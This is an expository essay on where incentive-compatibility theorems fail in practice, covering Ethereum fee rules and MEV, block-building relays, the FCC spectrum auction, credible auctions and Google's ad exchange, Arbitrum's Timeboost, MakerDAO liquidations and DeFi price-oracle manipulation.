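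Earlier theory, which assumed that prices move smoothly, put the profit from arbitrage between this pool and outside markets at only $48 a day. When Ladóczki and colleagues allowed for sudden jumps, their estimate rose to $1,454 a day. They regard this arbitrage as benign because it keeps the pool's price in line with the wider market. However, the people who supplied the pool's tokens lose money when somebody trades against an outdated price.

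These figures can't be meaningfully added together because they cover different strategies and periods. The method also matters a lot, even when the target is the same. Mancino and Sevim cite a re-measurement of arbitrage and sandwich attacks before Ethereum's switch to validators in 2022, which was done after earlier methods were found to miss cases and count false ones. It arrived at about $675 million. Whatever the exact total, a producer's income from ordering is plainly not zero, although the 2021 theorems require it to be.

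### Why fee rules cannot satisfy both sides

Roughgarden returned to the problem two years later with two co-authors. Bahrani, Garimidi and Roughgarden (2023), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design with Active Block Producers*, call a producer passive if only the fees matter to them, and active if they also care which block they publish. An active producer chooses the block B that maximises

V(B) + net fees

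where V(B) is the producer's private value for that block. It might come from arbitrage, or even from a bet with a friend, so it covers any outside payoff that depends on the block.

One proof shows that if a fee mechanism gives every user a dominant bid and asks active block producers, who can profit from ordering transactions, to do only what is in their own interest, then users never pay anything. Every mechanism that charges fees, including EIP-1559, must therefore either leave some users without a dominant bid or ask some producers to act against their own interest.

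The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that such a mechanism charges Anna a positive fee for a place in block B. Now suppose that a different producer privately values every transaction in B so highly that they would include them all regardless of fees or burns. This producer would include Anna's transaction even if she bid zero, and a user who bids zero pays zero. For her usual bid to remain her best one, it must also cost her nothing with this producer. But the fee depends only on the bids and the published block, and both producers publish B when Anna makes her usual bid. Her fee must therefore be zero with the first producer too, which contradicts the assumption that it was positive.

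Anna would exploit this by bidding below the recommended amount. Suppose the producer makes a fixed amount from each transaction regardless of what else is in the block, which Bahrani and colleagues call an additive valuation. Suppose also that EIP-1559 has no tips, the base fee is 10, and there are no other costs. Anna's transaction is worth 15 to her, and the producer can make 4 by trading immediately after it. The recommended bid is 10. If Anna bids 7, the producer collects 7, burns 10 and makes 4 from the trade, for a profit of 1. The producer therefore includes her transaction, and she saves 3.

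The same bid would have failed with a producer who could make only 2 from Anna's transaction, because including it would have cost that producer 1. Anna would have missed the gain of 5 she could have had by paying 10. Since she does not know which producer she faces, no bid is best in every case. Banning bids below the base fee would not help, because Anna could bid 10 and accept a private rebate of 3.

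Bahrani and colleagues define a transaction's maximum marginal value as the most that it could add to the producer's private value for any block. This amount limits the damage. In the tipless version, bidding above the recommendation never helps, and bidding below it by more than this amount guarantees exclusion. In the example the amount is 4, so Anna should never bid below 6 and can never save more than 4. If Ben is only sending money to a friend, the producer has nothing to extract, so Ben can follow the recommendation. The same limit holds for EIP-1559 itself outside demand spikes.

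This result is fairly reassuring about bidding but has little bearing on harm to traders, because users in the model care only whether the block includes their transactions. In a sandwich attack, the block includes the victim's transaction but the victim gets a worse price, a loss the calculation omits.

Bahrani and colleagues also proved that a mechanism satisfying both sides cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the maximum total benefit. If producers receive no fees, a producer may pass over transactions that are very valuable to users for a tiny private gain. They suggest abandoning simple bidding, hiding the contents of transactions from the producer until the block is final, or making producers compete so that their bids reveal what a block is worth to them. They did not prove that either of the last two would be enough.

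### Producers who look beyond one block

Azouvi and colleagues kept Roughgarden's model but dropped a different assumption, that block producers ignore income from later blocks. A producer who publishes an empty block gives up that block's tips, but the base fee then falls by an eighth. If that producer also produces the next block, users can offer part of the saving as a larger tip and still pay slightly less than usual.

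The proposal's own authors had thought that a producer would need more than half of the network to profit from empty blocks. Azouvi and colleagues found that the gamble pays on average when the producer's share p of the network satisfies

p > ε / (φb + (1 − α)ε)

Here ε is the normal tip, b the normal base fee, φ the adjustment rate of 1/8, and α the fraction of the tip that users save. If the tip is 1/25 of the base fee and α is one half, the threshold is 0.04 / 0.145, or about 28%. Azouvi and colleagues noted in 2023 that individual Ethereum pools controlled more than 30%. They also showed that once a larger producer has started keeping the fee low, a smaller one can profit by helping, without any agreement between them.

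Proof of stake makes this easier in one respect. Validators know at least 32 blocks in advance when their turns will come, so a producer can wait for two turns in a row and avoid the gamble. (Control of consecutive blocks also matters for price feeds, which a later section covers.)

One weakness of the argument is that it assumes steady demand and users who watch the base fee closely enough to raise their tips at the right moment. Another is that it counts only tips, although a validator who proposes an empty block also loses any MEV that will not still be available in the next block. Azouvi and colleagues relied on theory and simulation, so their results show that an incentive can exist, but not that anyone on Ethereum has acted on it.

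They considered several repairs. Halving the base fee's adjustment rate would roughly double the share a manipulator needs, but the fee would respond more slowly to real changes in demand. Averaging the sizes of the last two blocks makes the problem worse, because the fee stays low for longer. They recommended an average that gives each older block a smaller weight, which made the manipulation much less profitable in their simulations.

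### Selling the right to build a block

In practice, Ethereum's main response to MEV has been to separate the job of building blocks from the job of proposing them. Finding arbitrage takes fast connections, capital and expertise, and validators who had these could have outearned the rest and grown. With separation, traders known as searchers find the opportunities and pay specialist builders to include their transactions. Builders assemble complete blocks and bid for the right to have one published. The validator whose turn it is, the proposer, simply accepts the highest bid. A small validator can therefore earn a share of the MEV without knowing how to extract it. (Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, auctions priority to traders instead, as the next section explains.)

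Most of this happens through MEV-Boost, software that is not part of Ethereum's protocol. Builders send their blocks and bids to intermediaries called relays. The proposer sees only each block's header, a short summary, and signs the one with the highest bid. The relay then publishes the full block. Builders have to trust the relay to keep the block secret until the proposer signs, because a proposer who could read it earlier could take the profitable trades.

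This resembles the competition that Bahrani and colleagues suggested, but it has produced only a few strong competitors. Wu and colleagues reported in 2025 that three builders dominated the market and that two of them ran their own searchers. The number of major searchers still active in arbitrage with outside exchanges had fallen from 23 before October 2024 to 11 in early 2025. Such trades often used less than 2% of a block's space but supplied more than 15% of its value, so a builder with exclusive access to them had a large advantage in the bidding. The winning bid is close to a block's full value only if another builder can nearly match it. Separation has spread some of the income among validators, but it has also concentrated block building among a few builders.

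### The April 2023 relay case

Reliance on relays led to a large loss in April 2023. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, used an Ethereum validator to exploit MEV bots for $25 million. American prosecutors charged them with wire fraud and money laundering. Their trial in November 2025 ended in a mistrial when the jury could not agree. In November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them.

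According to Chowdhary (2026) in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, the acquittal depended on a bug in the Ultrasound relay. The case involved a block header with falsified fields, but on Chowdhary's account the relay would have behaved the same way if the fields had been accurate.

This case does not test the theorems about EIP-1559, which concern fees and do not cover relays. The relay that failed was a program that builders and searchers had to trust, in a market that grew up because producers could earn more than fees. The brothers' acquittal on the criminal charges did not make the relay's secrecy any more reliable for the bots that had depended on it.

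## Auctions for spectrum, advertising and blockchain priority

Vickrey's proof rests on several assumptions, including that bidders can trust whoever runs the auction, as builders who used the Ultrasound relay had to. Governments and companies have relied on that proof, or similar ones, in much larger markets than the one for Ethereum blocks. In the American spectrum auction of 2016–17, the assumption that each seller had only one thing to sell was false.

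### The broadcast incentive auction

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the American airwaves, wanted to move frequencies from television to mobile phones. It bought licences from television stations in one auction and sold the freed spectrum to phone companies in another. The phone companies paid $19.6 billion, the stations received $10.1 billion, and most of the difference went to the Treasury. The FCC packed the stations that kept their licences into fewer channels. Nearby stations on the same channel interfere with each other, so only certain combinations of stations would fit.

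The FCC bought the licences through a descending clock auction. It offered every station a high price and lowered the offers round by round. A station could drop out at any time and keep broadcasting, but each one that did took up room in the remaining channels. When a station still in the auction could no longer fit in those channels, the FCC froze its offer and bought the licence at that price.

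An owner whose only station is worth 300 loses nothing by staying in while the offer is 400, because the offer may freeze above 300 and the owner can still leave if it doesn't. Once the offer reaches 300, staying can only lead to a sale at 300 or less. The owner can work this out without thinking about any other station.

The economist Shengwu Li named this property obvious strategy-proofness in 2017. The recommended strategy is obviously dominant if, from the first point where it differs from any alternative, its worst possible result is at least as good as the alternative's best. Vickrey's sealed-bid auction fails this test. If Anna values the item at 10 and bids 12, her best possible result is a gain of 10, which happens if nobody else bids. If she bids 10, her worst possible result is to lose the auction and gain nothing. Bidding 10 is still dominant, but to see this she has to compare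 the two bids separately for each combination of bids her rivals might make.

Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal, who developed the theory of the FCC's clock auction, proved that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy if bidders are "single-minded", which requires each to have only one object for sale. But *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025) counted 482 owners of the 1,670 eligible stations in UHF, the main frequency band involved, and 180 of those owners had more than one station.

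Between 2011 and 2015, the private equity firms LocusPoint, NRJ and OTA bought 48 stations for at least $380 million with the FCC's spectrum auction in mind. Many were failing businesses on the edges of big cities, and OTA bought 11 in the Pittsburgh market alone. The FCC welcomed such investors because it worried that "sentimental" owners, such as churches and colleges, would refuse to sell. Its limits on joint ownership were meant to protect competition for advertising, and they exempted low-power stations, which made up 33 of the 48.

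### Withholding one station to raise the price of another

Doraszelski and colleagues give a small example of what an owner of several stations can do. Three stations are in the auction, and the FCC has room to keep only one on the air. One firm owns two stations, worth 100 and 300, and a rival owns the third, worth 500. The FCC's offers start at 900.

If everyone bids truthfully, the rival leaves at 500 and takes the only channel. The firm sells both its stations at 500 and gains 400 + 200 = 600. If the firm instead withdraws the station it values at 300 at the start, that station takes the channel, the other two offers freeze at 900, and the firm gains 800 on the one station it sells. The rival gains 400. The FCC still gets two licences but pays 1,800 instead of 1,000.

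The real auction scaled each station's offer by a "broadcast volume", written φ, which was higher for stations that served more people or interfered with more neighbours. Let s be the base price at which the rival would leave, and v the value of the station that the firm might withhold. Withholding pays when

(900 − s) × φ(sold) > s × φ(withheld) − v

The left side is the extra money the firm gets for the station it sells, and the right side is the profit it gives up on the station it withholds. In the example φ is 1 throughout, so the comparison is 400 > 200. The strategy works best when the owner withholds a low-volume station and sells a high-volume one.

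Milgrom and Segal's theory offers some protection against collusion, since no group of single-minded bidders can depart from truthful bidding in a way that leaves every member strictly better off. That doesn't rule out this manoeuvre, because the withheld station loses 200 while its sister station gains 400. Separate owners would have needed a side payment to agree to it, but a single owner receives both the loss and the gain.

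The private equity firms' next moves are consistent with withholding. They sold only 19 of their 48 stations in the auction and another 26 soon afterwards. NRJ made $527 million on the 7 stations it sold to the FCC and lost $3.5 million on the 7 it sold later. OTA made $402 million on its sales to the FCC and lost $1.6 million on its later sales, while LocusPoint lost money overall. But these firms held only about 4% of the stations that belonged to chains, and most joint ownership was much older than the auction and unrelated to it.

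There is also some evidence that bidders behaved as the theorem predicts where its assumption was true. Doraszelski and colleagues compared their estimates of stations' values with the prices at which the stations dropped out. The two moved roughly one for one, as they would under truthful bidding, among stations that were valuable mainly as running businesses and whose owners had no other station in the country. The individual estimates were noisy, though, and were far off for stations worth little beyond their licences.

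### How large the effect was

Doraszelski and colleagues simulated the auction to measure the cost of withholding. They estimated each station's value from advertising revenue, industry accounts and past sales, and drew 100 sets of plausible values to allow for error. In the baseline, every station bid truthfully, as if each had a separate owner. In the strategic version, an owner with several stations in one local market could either bid truthfully on each or withhold it entirely. They ran every combination of these choices, more than five million auctions for one spectrum target, and kept the combinations in which no owner could gain by changing its own bids.

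The FCC first aimed to clear 126 megahertz of spectrum. At that target, withholding raised simulated payouts by 42.4%, from $15.8 billion to $22.5 billion. But phone companies would not pay enough for that much spectrum, and the auction closed at 84 megahertz. At that level, withholding raised simulated payouts by 13.5%, or $334 million. Owners with only one station in a market withheld nothing and still received 12.9% more. On average, owners withheld only about 29 of the 498 stations that shared a local market with another station of the same owner.

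The percentages are much less certain than they look. The simulation predicted total payouts of $2.8 billion at the final target, against the $10.1 billion that stations received, partly because it assumed every eligible station would take part, when barely half did. With the actual participants, simulated payouts rose to $4.8 billion and the effect of withholding fell to 9.8%. The simulation may also understate the effect, because it ignored strategies that spanned several markets. When Doraszelski and colleagues let NRJ coordinate its bids in Philadelphia with one station in neighbouring Harrisburg, Philadelphia's payouts rose by another 6.3%. I would not estimate the FCC's loss by multiplying any of these percentages by $10.1 billion.

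A simple proposed repair would require owners who withhold a station to also withhold any of their stations with a higher broadcast volume. They could then no longer withhold a low-volume station to raise the price of a higher-volume one. In the simulations, this cut the payout increase to 4.6% at the first target and 3.9% at the final one. The rule restricts owners of several stations without changing the clock or the theorem, though it might have faced legal objections, which were not part of the simulations.

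Taxpayers bore most of the cost of withholding. For a given amount of spectrum, the simulated FCC bought nearly as sensible a set of stations with withholding as without it, but paid more for them.

### The trilemma of credible auctions

The FCC had little reason to cheat in its own auction. A private operator that keeps part of the revenue has more reason to, because a fake bid can raise the price. Akbarpour and Li imagine an auctioneer who speaks to each bidder separately by telephone. They call an auction credible if the auctioneer can't earn more by breaking the rules in a way that would look honest to each bidder.

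Their finding about sealed bids is part of a trilemma. If bidders' private values are drawn independently from the same distribution, a revenue-maximising auction that charges only the winner can have any two of the properties in the table below, but not all three. Each pair defines a familiar auction format.

| Format | Sealed bids | Truthful bidding dominant | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | yes | yes | no |
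| First-price | yes | no | yes |
| Ascending | no | yes | yes |

The conflict arises because truthful bidding can be dominant only if the winner's price depends on other people's bids. In a sealed-bid auction, the auctioneer sees every bid before naming that price. In an ascending auction, the auctioneer learns this information more slowly, so one who invents a bid to push the price up doesn't know whether the last real bidder is about to quit, which would leave the item unsold. With the right reserve price, this risk outweighs the possible gain. Banchio and colleagues also found, in a model where sellers have private costs, that an ascending auction restores credibility where the best first-price auction loses it.

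Auctioneers have raised prices after seeing the bids when bidders could not detect it. Akbarpour and Li repeat the confession of a Connecticut auctioneer who had run second-price sales by mail. When a regular customer sent in high bids, the auctioneer charged him the full amount on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower. The customer had no way of noticing. They also quote a 2017 report in the trade publication Digiday about online advertising exchanges that raised their minimum prices after the bids had come in. The practice survived because neither buyers nor sellers could see all the data.

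### Google's advertising exchange

Online advertising needs sealed bids because the exchange has to sell the space in the milliseconds before a web page loads. Google ran the largest ad exchange. It also supplied the software that publishers (website owners) used to offer their space, and some of the main tools that advertisers used to bid. *Doubleclick Ad Exchange Auction* (Mansour, Muthukrishnan and Nisan, 2012) described the exchange's format at the time as an "Optional Second Price" auction, a variant of Vickrey's. Google switched to first-price bidding in 2019.

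In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema in Virginia found that Google had acted illegally in its advertising-technology business. According to DLA Piper's *New York federal court applies broad preclusive effect* (2025), Judge Kevin Castel in New York relied on that decision in October 2025 to rule for publishers and advertisers in their own cases. He held that Google had monopolised the markets for publisher software and ad exchanges, and had unlawfully tied the two products. Neither monopolisation nor tying requires proof that an auctioneer misstated a price, so these rulings don't by themselves establish that Google rigged a second-price auction.

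The more specific descriptions come from competitors and state governments that have sued Google, and they are allegations. PubMatic's *Amended Complaint* (2026) is one such filing, from a rival exchange. It lists several programmes that, on its account, altered the bidding:

- "Last Look" let Google's exchange see the best price that rival exchanges had offered before it settled its own. Index Exchange, another rival, compared this to opening the envelope with the winning bid and then bidding, as PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* reports.
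- Dynamic revenue share adjusted Google's commission from one auction to the next. Suppose a rival offered the publisher 6, and the best bid on Google's exchange was 7. A commission of 20% would leave the publisher 5.60, and Google would lose. By taking a smaller cut on that sale, it could win.
- Project Poirot, which began in 2017, reduced the bids that Google's buying tool sent to rival exchanges. Index Exchange puts the reductions at up to 90% and says that bids sent to Google's own exchange stayed at full price.

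Project Bernanke, which also appears in PubMatic's complaint, is closest to the trilemma. Texas and other states described it in their own suit, and Google disputes their account. Suppose two advertisers using Google's buying tool bid 10 and 8 for a space, and the best outside bid is 5. In an honest second-price auction, the winner pays 8 and the publisher receives 8 minus commission. The states alleged that Google charged the advertiser 8 but dropped the bid of 8 from the exchange's auction, so the publisher's payment was based on 5. They alleged that Google then used the difference to raise its customers' bids in other auctions they would have lost.

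Akbarpour and Li give a textbook example of this, in which a middleman quotes the buyer a higher price than the seller asked for and keeps the difference, and neither side can tell. On the states' account, the advertiser in my example paid what Vickrey's rule prescribes and had no reason to regret bidding 10, but the publisher lost money. A theorem about bidders' incentives can therefore hold while the operator takes money from the seller.

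On 2 September 2026, Brinkema declined to break up Google's ad-tech business but ordered the company to change some of its practices (JOPR, *Google keeps its ad-tech business after antitrust remedy ruling*, 2026). So for now Google, which runs the auction, still has stakes on several sides of it.

Cryptography offers another way out of the trilemma. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) summarises a design by Ferreira and Weinberg called the deferred-revelation auction. Every bidder first publishes a commitment, a scrambled version of the bid that reveals nothing but can't be changed later. Bidders open their commitments only after all of them are in. An operator who wants to insert a fake bid must choose it without seeing the other bids, and forfeits a deposit if it later hides the fake one. For a certain class of value distributions, the design is truthful, credible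 and revenue-maximising at once. But it needs a blockchain, or some other public channel, on which nobody can block a message. It also needs two rounds of messages, which are hard to fit into an auction that lasts milliseconds.

### Arbitrum's auction for a head start

Arbitrum's sequencer, the central computer that orders transactions, used to process them strictly by arrival time. Traders who wanted to be first spent money on faster connections and flooded the network with speculative transactions. In April 2025 Arbitrum introduced Timeboost, which sells a head start. Once a minute, a sealed-bid second-price auction gives one bidder exclusive use of an express lane, and the sequencer delays everyone else's transactions by 200 milliseconds. The designers hoped to reduce racing and spam, make access fairer, and bring the profit from ordering to Arbitrum's DAO, the organisation through which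 its token holders govern it.

Messias and Ferreira Torres (2026), in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, examined all 494,608 auctions up to 13 April 2026. The trading firms Selini Capital and Wintermute and the reseller Kairos won 99.74% of the rounds. The typical round had two bids.

None of this contradicts Vickrey's theorem, which doesn't specify how many people will compete or who will win. If the same two firms can earn the most from a head start every minute, a truthful auction should keep selling it to them. But Timeboost's designers wanted broad access, and they failed to achieve it.

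Messias and Ferreira Torres also report that the winning bid averaged 2.46 times the price paid, and describe the large firms as tending to overbid. The ratio doesn't establish this, because truthful bids in a second-price auction will be far apart when two bidders value the prize very differently. Showing overbidding would require knowing what a minute of express-lane access was worth to the winner. The available estimates suggest that the big firms did well. Wintermute paid 1,079 ether for access and made about 2,267 ether from arbitrage through the express lane.

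The evidence on whether Timeboost reduced spam is mixed. Of 48.5 million transactions sent through the express lane, 30.49% failed, often because a trade cancelled itself after another trader got there first or the price moved. But the failure rate for Arbitrum as a whole fell slightly, from 13.83% before Timeboost to 12.61% after it. The later rate works out at about 11.8% for ordinary transactions alone. Messias and Ferreira Torres conclude that Timeboost moved spam from the regular queue to the express lane. The figures fit that conclusion, but the overall failure rate also fell, and a before-and-after comparison can't show whether Timeboost was the cause. The theorem doesn't cover spam either, since it applies to bids for the lane and not to what the winner sends through it.

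### Resale and falling prices

Kairos bids for the express lane and then sells access by the transaction. Demand for this is obvious, because winners used the lane in only about 11% of the blocks produced during their minute. The service was not very reliable. In one block, Kairos sent six transactions through the lane, and the last four failed. All six succeeded when Messias and Ferreira Torres replayed each one on its own at the top of the block. Kairos had apparently not checked whether its customers were chasing the same opportunities, and it earned nothing from the failed transactions.

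At first the business also lost money, because Kairos generally spent far more on the auctions than its customers paid for access. Then it opened dedicated channels for arbitrage between Arbitrum and outside exchanges, which customers paid for off the blockchain, and Selini and Wintermute began sending their trades through it. From 13 February 2026, Kairos won 91% of the rounds. The average price per round fell from $10–30 to $5.65.

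Resale undermines the assumption in Vickrey's proof that a losing bidder gains nothing. Suppose a minute in the express lane is worth 20 to a trader who needs it for only a few transactions. Kairos bids 12 for the lane and will carry those transactions for 3. If the trader bids 20, it wins, pays 12 and gains 8. If it stays out of the auction and pays Kairos 3, it gains 17, so truthful bidding is no longer its best choice.

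The effect on the seller is the same as when Anna paid Ben to stay away. A second-price auction sells at the runner-up's bid, and the strongest rival bidders had become the winner's customers. This doesn't require an agreement to suppress bids, and Messias and Ferreira Torres don't document one, although they say the design allows for collusion. By the end of the study, Timeboost had earned the DAO 2,443 ether, about $7.1 million, so it captured some of the profit from ordering transactions, but that income was shrinking.

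### MakerDAO's liquidations in March 2020

MakerDAO's collateral auctions had no proof of incentive compatibility. Its smart contracts lent Dai, a token designed to be worth one dollar, to people who deposited ether as collateral. If the ether's value fell too close to the size of the loan, the contracts auctioned the ether for Dai. The designers expected automated bidders, called keepers, to compete until the price was close to the market price. A bid won if nobody beat it within ten minutes.

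On 12 March 2020, as markets fell at the start of the pandemic, ether lost more than 40% of its value in a day and thousands of loans went into liquidation. Other Ethereum users were rushing to trade at the same time, which drove up transaction fees; EIP-1559 was still more than a year away. Many keepers' programs offered fees that had been ample the day before but were now too low, so their bids sat in the queue. Some keepers also ran out of Dai. A few bidders whose transactions did get through noticed that they had no competition and won with bids of zero or close to it.

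Bidders in MakerDAO's auctions won ether worth roughly $8 million for nothing. The borrowers whose collateral was sold this way lost all of it, when they should have got back whatever was left after repaying their loans. The system was left several million dollars short and raised the money by creating and selling new governance tokens. MakerDAO soon gave bidders hours instead of minutes to respond, and in 2021 it replaced the auction with one in which the price starts high and falls until someone buys.

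The bidders who bid zero broke no rule, and an incentive-compatibility proof would not have prevented the outcome. A lone bidder in an ascending auction should bid the minimum. A Vickrey auction would also have sold the ether for nothing if only one bid had arrived and the seller had set no reserve. The assumption that every bid arrives failed because the fall in price that set off the auctions also jammed the network that the bidders needed. A designer who treated lost messages as rare, random accidents would have badly underestimated the risk.

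### Warnings from auction theorists

Economists had described most of these weaknesses before any of the four failures became public. In 1990, Michael Rothkopf, Thomas Teisberg and Edward Kahn asked why Vickrey auctions were so rare. One of their answers, which Akbarpour and Li cite, was that bidders fear the auctioneer will cheat. Another was that a truthful bid gives away information. If a contractor reveals how cheaply it can do a job, its suppliers and workers may ask for a share of the profit. The proof leaves this out because it covers only the auction itself.

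Ausubel and Milgrom also showed, in their 2006 critique of the multi-item VCG mechanism, that an additional bidder can reduce the seller's revenue. Suppose one bidder offers 2 for a pair of items and another offers 2 for one of them. Whoever wins pays 2. If a third bidder then offers 2 for the other item, the two single-item bidders win and revenue falls to zero, because both pay nothing, as in the case that Caminati and colleagues worked through.

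A bidder may therefore want to invent that third person. Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara studied such false-name bids in the early 2000s, with internet auctions in mind. They proved that no auction for several items can always give the items to the people who value them most, never charge bidders more than they offered, and always make false names unprofitable. The VCG mechanism is safe from false names when the items are substitutes for every bidder, meaning roughly that having one never makes another more valuable. It is vulnerable when a bidder wants a pair of items and has little use for just one.

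The FCC knew which stations shared an owner, but the theorem behind its clock auction assumed that each station was separately owned. On a blockchain, the operator usually can't tell which accounts belong to the same bidder. This limits the repairs available to Timeboost, for which Messias and Ferreira Torres consider a cap on how often one bidder may win. False names gain a bidder nothing in an ordinary auction for a single express lane, but under a cap, a firm that had used up its wins could bid again from a new account.

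## Price oracles that read a market

MakerDAO's program could auction a borrower's ether only because it could detect that ether's price had fallen. Other blockchain lending programs also need price data, because their lenders cannot sue a borrower who disappears and must rely on collateral. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) gives typical collateral requirements of 125% to 150% of the loan. If a program overvalues the collateral, someone can borrow more than it is worth and never repay, and the people who supplied the money take the loss.

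A smart contract gets prices from an oracle, a system that supplies a blockchain program with facts it cannot observe. The simplest price oracle reads the current price from a decentralised exchange on the same blockchain.

### How a pool of tokens sets a price

Many decentralised exchanges use an automated market maker instead of a list of buyers and sellers. This is a smart contract that holds a pool of two tokens and trades with anyone according to a formula. Under the constant-product rule, which Uniswap made popular, a pool that holds x of one token and y of the other must keep x × y unchanged in every trade, ignoring fees. The pool's price for the first token is y / x.

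Suppose a pool holds 100 ether and 200,000 dollar tokens, so its price for ether is 2,000 dollar tokens. Clara adds another 200,000 dollar tokens. Keeping the product of the two balances the same leaves 50 ether in the pool, so she receives the other 50. She has paid an average of 4,000 per ether, and the pool's price has risen to 400,000 / 50 = 8,000.

If other exchanges still sell ether for 2,000, Ben can buy 50 there for 100,000 and sell them to the pool for 200,000. That brings the pool's price back to 2,000. Ben gains 100,000, which is what Clara lost by overpaying.

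### What the theorems prove about these prices

Angeris, Kao and colleagues (2019), in *An analysis of Uniswap markets*, turned this argument into a theorem. Let m be the outside price, p the pool's price, and γ the fraction of a payment that remains after the pool's fee. Uniswap charged 0.3%, so γ was 0.997. If nobody can make a riskless profit by trading between the two markets, then

γm ≤ p ≤ m / γ

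If the outside price is 2,000, the pool's price must lie between 1,994 and about 2,006, because outside that band someone like Ben could make money by pushing it back.

*Improved Price Oracles* (Angeris and Chitra, 2020) extended the result to a broad family of market makers that included every such design then in use. It proved that an arbitrageur facing fixed outside prices earns the most by making the pool's price match them, and that no series of smaller trades earns more than the best single trade. This is close to an incentive-compatibility theorem for price reporting, because the most profitable trade also corrects the price.

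Angeris and colleagues also calculated what it costs to push the price away from its true level. Without fees, multiplying the price by r costs

y × (√r + 1/√r − 2)

where y is the pool's reserve of dollar tokens. Clara multiplied the price by 4, so she lost 200,000 × (2 + 1/2 − 2) = 100,000. Raising it by 21% would have cost her only about 1,800. The cost grows in proportion to the reserves, but small changes are cheap even in a large pool. Angeris and colleagues therefore warned that programs using such a pool as an oracle should not be very sensitive to small price movements. They judged the practice "at least at first glance, sound".

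The theorems assume that the outside market is infinitely liquid, meaning that its price stays the same however much anyone trades there. They also assume that arbitrageurs get a chance to trade. Angeris and colleagues saw the second assumption fail briefly in their simulation, where the pool's price could leave the band when an ordinary trader acted last in a time step and stay outside it until the arbitrageurs acted again. They attributed this to how the simulation worked, but on a real blockchain a lending program can read the price during such an interval.

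A third assumption is that people profit only from trading between the pool and the outside market. Someone who can borrow against collateral valued at the pool's price can also profit from the loan. The formula above gives the cost of corruption, meaning what it costs to make the oracle give a false answer. It doesn't limit the profit from corruption, meaning what the false answer earns, which depends on how much lenders will lend at that price. Clara can lose 100,000 in the pool and still profit if the false price lets her borrow 300,000 more than her collateral is worth.

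### Flash loans and the attacker's capital

Designers could once hope that few attackers had enough money for such a trade. Clara needed 200,000 for hers and would have needed 200 million in a pool a thousand times larger.

Flash loans, which need no collateral, removed that obstacle. Qin and colleagues found that Aave, the largest pool of such loans, had more than $1 billion available by September 2020 and charged 0.09%. It had made 5,616 flash loans since January, most for ordinary purposes such as arbitrage. In July, for example, one trader borrowed about $2 million and made about $16,000 from a price difference between two pools.

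The theorems themselves do not assume limited capital. Angeris and Chitra even let their arbitrageur borrow any amount, provided the loan is repaid at the end of the trade, almost as in a flash loan. In their model the borrower corrects the price, but flash loans offered the same money to anyone who wanted to distort it.

They also worsened the timing problem. Nobody else can trade in the middle of a transaction, so a lender that reads a pool's price during one may get a false price before any arbitrageur can correct it.

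### The bZx incidents

In February 2020, two people or groups used flash loans to take money from bZx, an Ethereum program for lending and for trading with borrowed funds. The first incident, on 15 February, involved a software fault. bZx's own program made a trade at nearly three times the market price. According to Qin and colleagues, its code contained a check that should have rejected the trade, but the program did not invoke it properly. Quantstamp's *10 Quick and Dirty Facts about the bZx Hacks* points out that this incident was not oracle manipulation, although press accounts often treat both incidents that way.

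The 18 February incident did involve the oracle. bZx valued a dollar token using its prices on two blockchain exchanges, one of which was Uniswap. Someone used a flash loan to distort both prices, then borrowed ether against the overvalued tokens. Qin and colleagues put the profit at 2,381 ether, or about $635,000, for a transaction fee of $119.

The Block (2020) reported a combined loss of about $943,000. The total may have been higher, because Qin and colleagues calculated that lenders lost 2,331 ether, worth about $617,000 that day, in the first incident alone.

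bZx had no proved guarantee that its loans would stay covered. Uniswap's price did have a theorem behind it, and the incident did not contradict that theorem. Arbitrageurs could still profit by restoring the price afterwards, but by then bZx had lent the money.

bZx's co-founder Kyle Kistner blamed the existing oracle for the second incident and announced a replacement, as The Block's *bZx outlines changes in development framework after DeFi lending protocol exploits* (2020) reported. The new design would draw on several sources, including Chainlink, a network whose operators report prices from outside the blockchain. Other projects were slower to learn. The security researcher samczsun (2020), in *So you want to use a price oracle*, complained that many had made very similar mistakes since he described this kind of attack in late 2019. The latest example was Harvest Finance, whose users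 lost $33 million.

### Averaging prices over time

Uniswap's second version, released in 2020, offered another defence by letting programs calculate a time-weighted average price (TWAP), often over 30 minutes, from prices recorded between blocks. A flash loan is little use against this average because the borrower must repay it before the transaction ends. An attacker who wants to move the average must leave a false price in place until the next block, when arbitrageurs can trade against it. The attacker's losses to these arbitrageurs make up most of the cost of manipulation.

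A long averaging period gives more protection, but the price it produces is out of date when the market moves quickly. *ACon²* (2022) describes this trade-off and attributes a loss at the lender Inverse Finance mainly to a period that was too short.

TWAPs came with estimates of the cost of manipulation, but no proof that manipulation could never be profitable. Developers generally assumed that the cost rose in proportion to the length of the averaging window. *TWAP Oracle Attacks* (Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer, 2022) showed that this overestimates the cost for TWAPs that use the arithmetic mean, because concentrating the distortion in one block costs less than sustaining it over many. Manipulation becomes "orders of magnitude cheaper" if the attacker colludes with someone who produces two blocks in a row. That producer can keep arbitrageurs' trades out of the second block, which largely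 removes the attacker's expected loss to them.

Under proof of work, miners normally could not know who would find the next block, although Mackinga and colleagues noted that selfish mining offered a way round this. Ethereum's validators, who replaced miners in September 2022, do know their turns in advance. Shortly before the switch, ChainSecurity's *Why is Oracle Manipulation after the Merge so cheap?* (2022) warned that this would make TWAPs cheap to manipulate. The switch made one of Uniswap's security assumptions false, even though Uniswap's code had not changed.

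A month after the switch, Uniswap's developers published their own estimates in *Uniswap v3 TWAP Oracles in Proof of Stake* (Adams, Wan and Zinsmeister, 2022). They studied the exchange's third version, which uses a geometric mean and so is less sensitive to a single extreme price. For a leading pool of ether and dollar tokens, they estimated that moving the 30-minute average by 20% over two blocks would require about $710 billion, which they called infeasible. With three consecutive blocks, the estimate fell to $978 million.

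Adams and colleagues also estimated how often a validator would get three blocks in a row. A validator with 1% of the total stake could expect this about once every five months, and one with 10% about 181 times a month. They thought that large validators would refrain from exploiting this because users would lose confidence in them. As with Nakamoto's argument about miners, nobody has shown that this damage would always exceed the profit.

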